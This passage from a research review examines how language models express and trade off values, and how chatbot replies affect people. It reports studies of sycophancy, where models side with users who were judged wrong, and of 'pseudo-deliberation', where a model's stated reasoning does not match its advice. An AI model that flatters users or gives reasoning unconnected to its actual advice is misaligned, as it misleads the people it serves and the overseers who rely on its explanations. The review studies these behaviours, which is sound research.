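To teach a model to infer a group's norms from conversation, a corpus would have to record which group a norm belongs to and which earlier turns reveal it. NormDial labels turns against norms already written down, so a model trained on it never has to discover one. The best training examples would probably be pairs of chats that end with the same message but come from two groups with conflicting norms, because no single polite style would work in both. The corpus would also need to label norms that a newcomer should refuse to adopt, such as habitual cruelty.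 Winiarek and colleagues warn that models which read norms better may also copy harmful ones more readily.

### Conflicts between values

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote three scenarios for each of twelve pairs of values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. In one that sets power against universalism, a country plans a huge river project that will make it dominant in the region but devastate the ecosystem downstream. GPT-4o turned the 36 scenarios into 1,440 questions. Ten models answered them, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 6 how well each answer fitted a given value.

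The models also filled in a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, where they could agree with one value without giving up another. Zhang and colleagues then compared each value's relative priority in the two settings. When the models had to choose between values, the priority of tradition and benevolence rose in all ten, by an average of 0.78 and 0.64 points respectively, while that of conformity fell in nine, by an average of 0.99.

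Another version of the questions required an immediate and binding decision. Compared with the ordinary conflicts, security rose in all ten models (0.58), conformity rose in eight (0.33) and tradition fell in nine (0.54). A developer who chose a model for its questionnaire answers could therefore get different priorities when a user brought it a real dilemma, and different ones again when the user needed an immediate decision.

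The pairings may explain part of the first shift. Benevolence was paired only with power and achievement, which the two models with published rankings put near the bottom, so it was likely to be preferred. But universalism was paired with the same two values and fell in eight models, so the pairings can't explain everything.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models roles, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist in a dispute over mass surveillance. The models' priorities moved in the expected direction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. When told to treat one value as a "single supreme principle", GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max put it first every time, even when it was hedonism. These results mainly show that models follow instructions.

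When invited to criticise a value, all ten models criticised tradition, conformity, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation. None criticised self-direction or universalism, and half did not criticise security, nor half benevolence. A user would therefore get help attacking tradition but meet some resistance when attacking independence.

GPT-4o's ratings are reasonably trustworthy here, since they correlated with three student annotators' ratings about as well as the students' ratings did with each other. But the scenarios are simpler than most real dilemmas, because each involves only two values and ends after one reply.

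*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) instead uses twelve Chinese social values, including patriotism, harmony, equality, the rule of law and friendliness. These are the "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes, though the paper describes them as rooted in Chinese culture. The topics for its dilemmas come from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The dataset is therefore better suited to testing whether a model supports official values than whether it understands what Chinese people care about.

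DeepSeek wrote 19,200 dilemmas, each with one option that upholds a value and one that gives it up. Two annotators reviewed every dilemma, and Xu and colleagues kept the 14,400 that both approved (agreement on a sample was kappa 0.80). Translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish brought the total to 86,400. The person who gives up the value does so for short-term or personal gain, so many of these dilemmas are closer to temptations than to conflicts between two things worth having.

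Four open models rated, on a scale of 100, how closely the option that upholds the value matched what they would do. For the same dilemmas, Mistral 7B averaged 91.4 in Russian but only 63.6 in Chinese. Qwen3-8B's ratings varied less, averaging 89.0 in Chinese and 93.7 in English. But when Qwen3-8B had to pick one of the two options, it gave the same option an average probability of only about 62% in each of Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian. (Xu and colleagues' table labels the 62% figures as ratings, but they match the choice rates quoted in the text.) A model's rating of an action is evidently a poor predictor of how often it would choose that action.

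A corpus of value conflicts would have to label both values in conflict and record which one the speaker put first. ValueNet's workers considered one value at a time, and ValuePrism lists competing considerations without ranking them. Someone would also have to collect people's own decisions. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compare the models with people facing the same dilemmas. Their results can show that a model's priorities shift between settings or languages, but not which priorities would suit the person asking.

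### Stated values and actual advice

A model may also declare one set of values and give advice based on another. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested this with 4,941 situations in which someone wants guidance. Each model had three tasks:

1. For each of Schwartz's ten values, it says whether advice to this person should encourage the value (+1), discourage it (−1) or do neither (0).
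2. It answers the person straight away.
3. It answers again, this time after writing out four steps of reasoning.

Two OpenAI models then find the values in each answer and label them on the same scale. The distance between the declared values and the advice is

D = (1/20) × Σ |v(k) − a(k)|

where v(k) is the declared label for value k and a(k) is the label for the advice. The sum runs over the ten values, and D ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a model declares that the user with the recital should be encouraged towards both benevolence and conformity, then recommends faking a fever. The advice encourages benevolence (no gap) but discourages conformity (a gap of 2). If the other eight labels match, D is 2/20, or 0.1.

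GPT-4o's average distance was 0.169 when it answered straight away and 0.179 when it reasoned first. A distance of 0.169 is a total gap of about 3.4 points per situation. For example, the advice might leave out three or four values that the model would encourage according to its earlier answers.

Rakshit and colleagues also measured how well the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score averaged over encourage, discourage and neither. On about 500 of the situations, four models scored as follows:

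| Model | Straight away | After reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning made three of the four models less consistent with their declared values. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, because the reasoning looks principled but the advice doesn't follow from it. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its answer. It was more likely to include security and universalism in both.

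The name is harsher than the evidence warrants. An answer that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral on it, so a model that declares five values and writes a short answer about two of them is scored as inconsistent on the other three. Leaving a value out can also result from good deliberation. Someone thinking about a friend's dilemma may consider the friend's career, decide that it doesn't matter much, and say nothing about it.

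The labelling also adds noise, because labels from OpenAI's models agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa about 0.62). The finding may also not hold for current systems. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four models, became more consistent when it reasoned, and the others are GPT-4o, from 2024, and two small models.

Rakshit and colleagues then tried to close the gap in GPT-4o's advice. Having other models correct its reasoning raised the score only from 0.432 to 0.444 after two rounds, while rewriting the final answer raised it from 0.451 to 0.577. Some of that second gain was guaranteed, because the system kept a rewrite only if the same labelling method rated it at least as close to the declared values. A blind comparison by people is more convincing. Excluding ties, they thought the rewritten answer fitted the declared values better in 65% to 68% of cases.

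A dialogue corpus could support this kind of test if it recorded what speakers say they value before a situation arises and what they say once they are in it. The labels should distinguish advice that contradicts a declared value from advice that omits it. In *Values in the Wild*, the model labelled only the values expressed in each reply, so there is no earlier statement of values to compare the reply with.

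### Disagreement between user and system

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens over ten turns when an assistant and a user favour conflicting values. Five of the scenarios set self-direction against security, and five set universalism against power. Gemma 4 played the user, while Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 each played the assistant. The team ran each of the 570 combinations of model, scenario and setting five times.

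To track the assistant's values, they trained a probe, a small program that estimates from the model's internal activity how strongly each of Schwartz's values is present. After each turn t they calculated

A(t) = z(a) − z(b)

where z(a) and z(b) are the standardised scores for the two competing values. A positive result means that the assistant leans towards value a.

Without any pressure, all three models favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow. When the researchers steered the assistant one way and the user pushed the other, the side that matched the model's original leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons, and it made little difference whether that side was the user or the assistant. A developer who wants an assistant to defend security when the user pushes for self-direction therefore has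 to overcome the model's own leaning as well as the user's pressure.

These averages over whole conversations hide some rapid changes. In one setting, the assistant had instructions to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. Qwen's score was 2.10 after its first reply, so a single-reply test would have suggested that the instructions worked very well, but it stayed between about 0.1 and 0.4 from the second reply on. The larger Llama model's score fell from 1.13 to 0.40, and the smaller one's held steady.

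Liscio and colleagues also tried changing the model's internal activity directly instead of giving it instructions. This kept to the intended direction better when both sides pushed against the model's leaning, but it could ruin the text. In the worst case, Qwen began repeating itself, and its coherence score dropped from about 84 to 22 out of 100. Instructions failed less visibly, because the replies stayed fluent while the values drifted.

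The probe is the weak point. It was trained partly on ValueNet, and the four values in these scenarios are the ones on which BERT did worst in Qiu and colleagues' tests. The probe's overall F1 score is about 0.6, and nobody compared its readings of the conversations with human judgments. Because it was trained on separate pieces of text, it may also be affected by the subject of a conversation. An assistant that keeps discussing safety because the user keeps raising it might seem to have adopted the user's values.

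No people took part, either. A real user might get annoyed, change the subject or be persuaded.

*Values in the Wild* labels how the assistant responds to the user's values, but only once per conversation, so it can't show when the assistant gives way. A corpus for testing this would need labels for both parties' values at every turn, a mark where one of them yields, and a judgment about whether yielding was right. For example, giving in to a user's love of risk is helpful when they are planning a holiday but dangerous when they are discussing the dose of a medicine.

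### Effects on the person

Kim and colleagues built ProsocialDialog assuming that corrective replies can steer people towards better behaviour, but they used GPT-3 to play the person being corrected. The closest test with real people comes from research on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter their users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. They collected 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, eleven models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. The same forum supplied some of ProsocialDialog's opening remarks.

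They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

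Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether they should apologise, do something to improve matters, and change certain things about themselves. Cheng and colleagues averaged these three answers to measure willingness to make amends. The table shows how people who met agreement differed from those who met disagreement:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
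|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had met with disagreement, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with agreement.

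Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to make amends after hearing that they were wrong than after hearing that they were right, which supports ProsocialDialog in one respect. It doesn't show that the correction helped, because no group received a neutral reply or no reply at all. In the live chat, the two groups averaged roughly 4.9 and 4.4 out of 7. Without a score for people who had talked to nobody, we can't tell whether disagreement made people more willing to make amends, agreement made them less willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparison and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval.

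*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other person's side.

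Much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may have come from the benefit of disagreement, which would support the approach taken in ProsocialDialog. Alternatively, people may have taken the neutral chatbot to be mildly approving, which would make the two groups alike. The experiments also measured different outcomes, since a person can understand the other side and still not want to apologise. The evidence therefore slightly favours Kim and colleagues' assumption but doesn't establish it.

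In their main experiment, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in twelve sessions. Users of the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. The chatbots' style made no difference to people's emotional well-being.

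Corrective replies can also put people off. In the three-week experiment, people were less willing to act on the challenging chatbot's advice than on the agreeable one's. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' participants were 13% more likely to say they would return to a chatbot that had agreed with them.

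The experiments provide less evidence about the three strategies that ProsocialDialog's workers used. In the experiment that varied tone, a friendly tone made no significant difference to willingness to make amends. But the friendly replies were only more casual and personal, and weren't designed to compare asking what the person wanted with suggesting something else to do. Cheng and colleagues did find that agreeable replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. This suggests adding a label to ProsocialDialog for whether a reply mentions that perspective.

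These participants also differ greatly from the people ProsocialDialog was built for. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts that were already over, partly to avoid distressing anyone. Someone planning to threaten a classmate may react to criticism quite differently, and so may people outside the United States. Both teams mostly measured opinions and intentions, so nobody knows how many participants later apologised, or whether the other person felt better.

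In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people with a current conflict to a neutral reply, a blunt correction, or a correction that uses one of the three strategies, and would contact both sides some weeks later. If correction accounts for half of the 0.49-point difference in the live chat, and answers vary as much as they did there, researchers would need about 950 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Cheng and colleagues had about 400. The resulting corpus would record what the person intended before and after the conversation, whether they broke it off, what they then did, and how the other person saw it.
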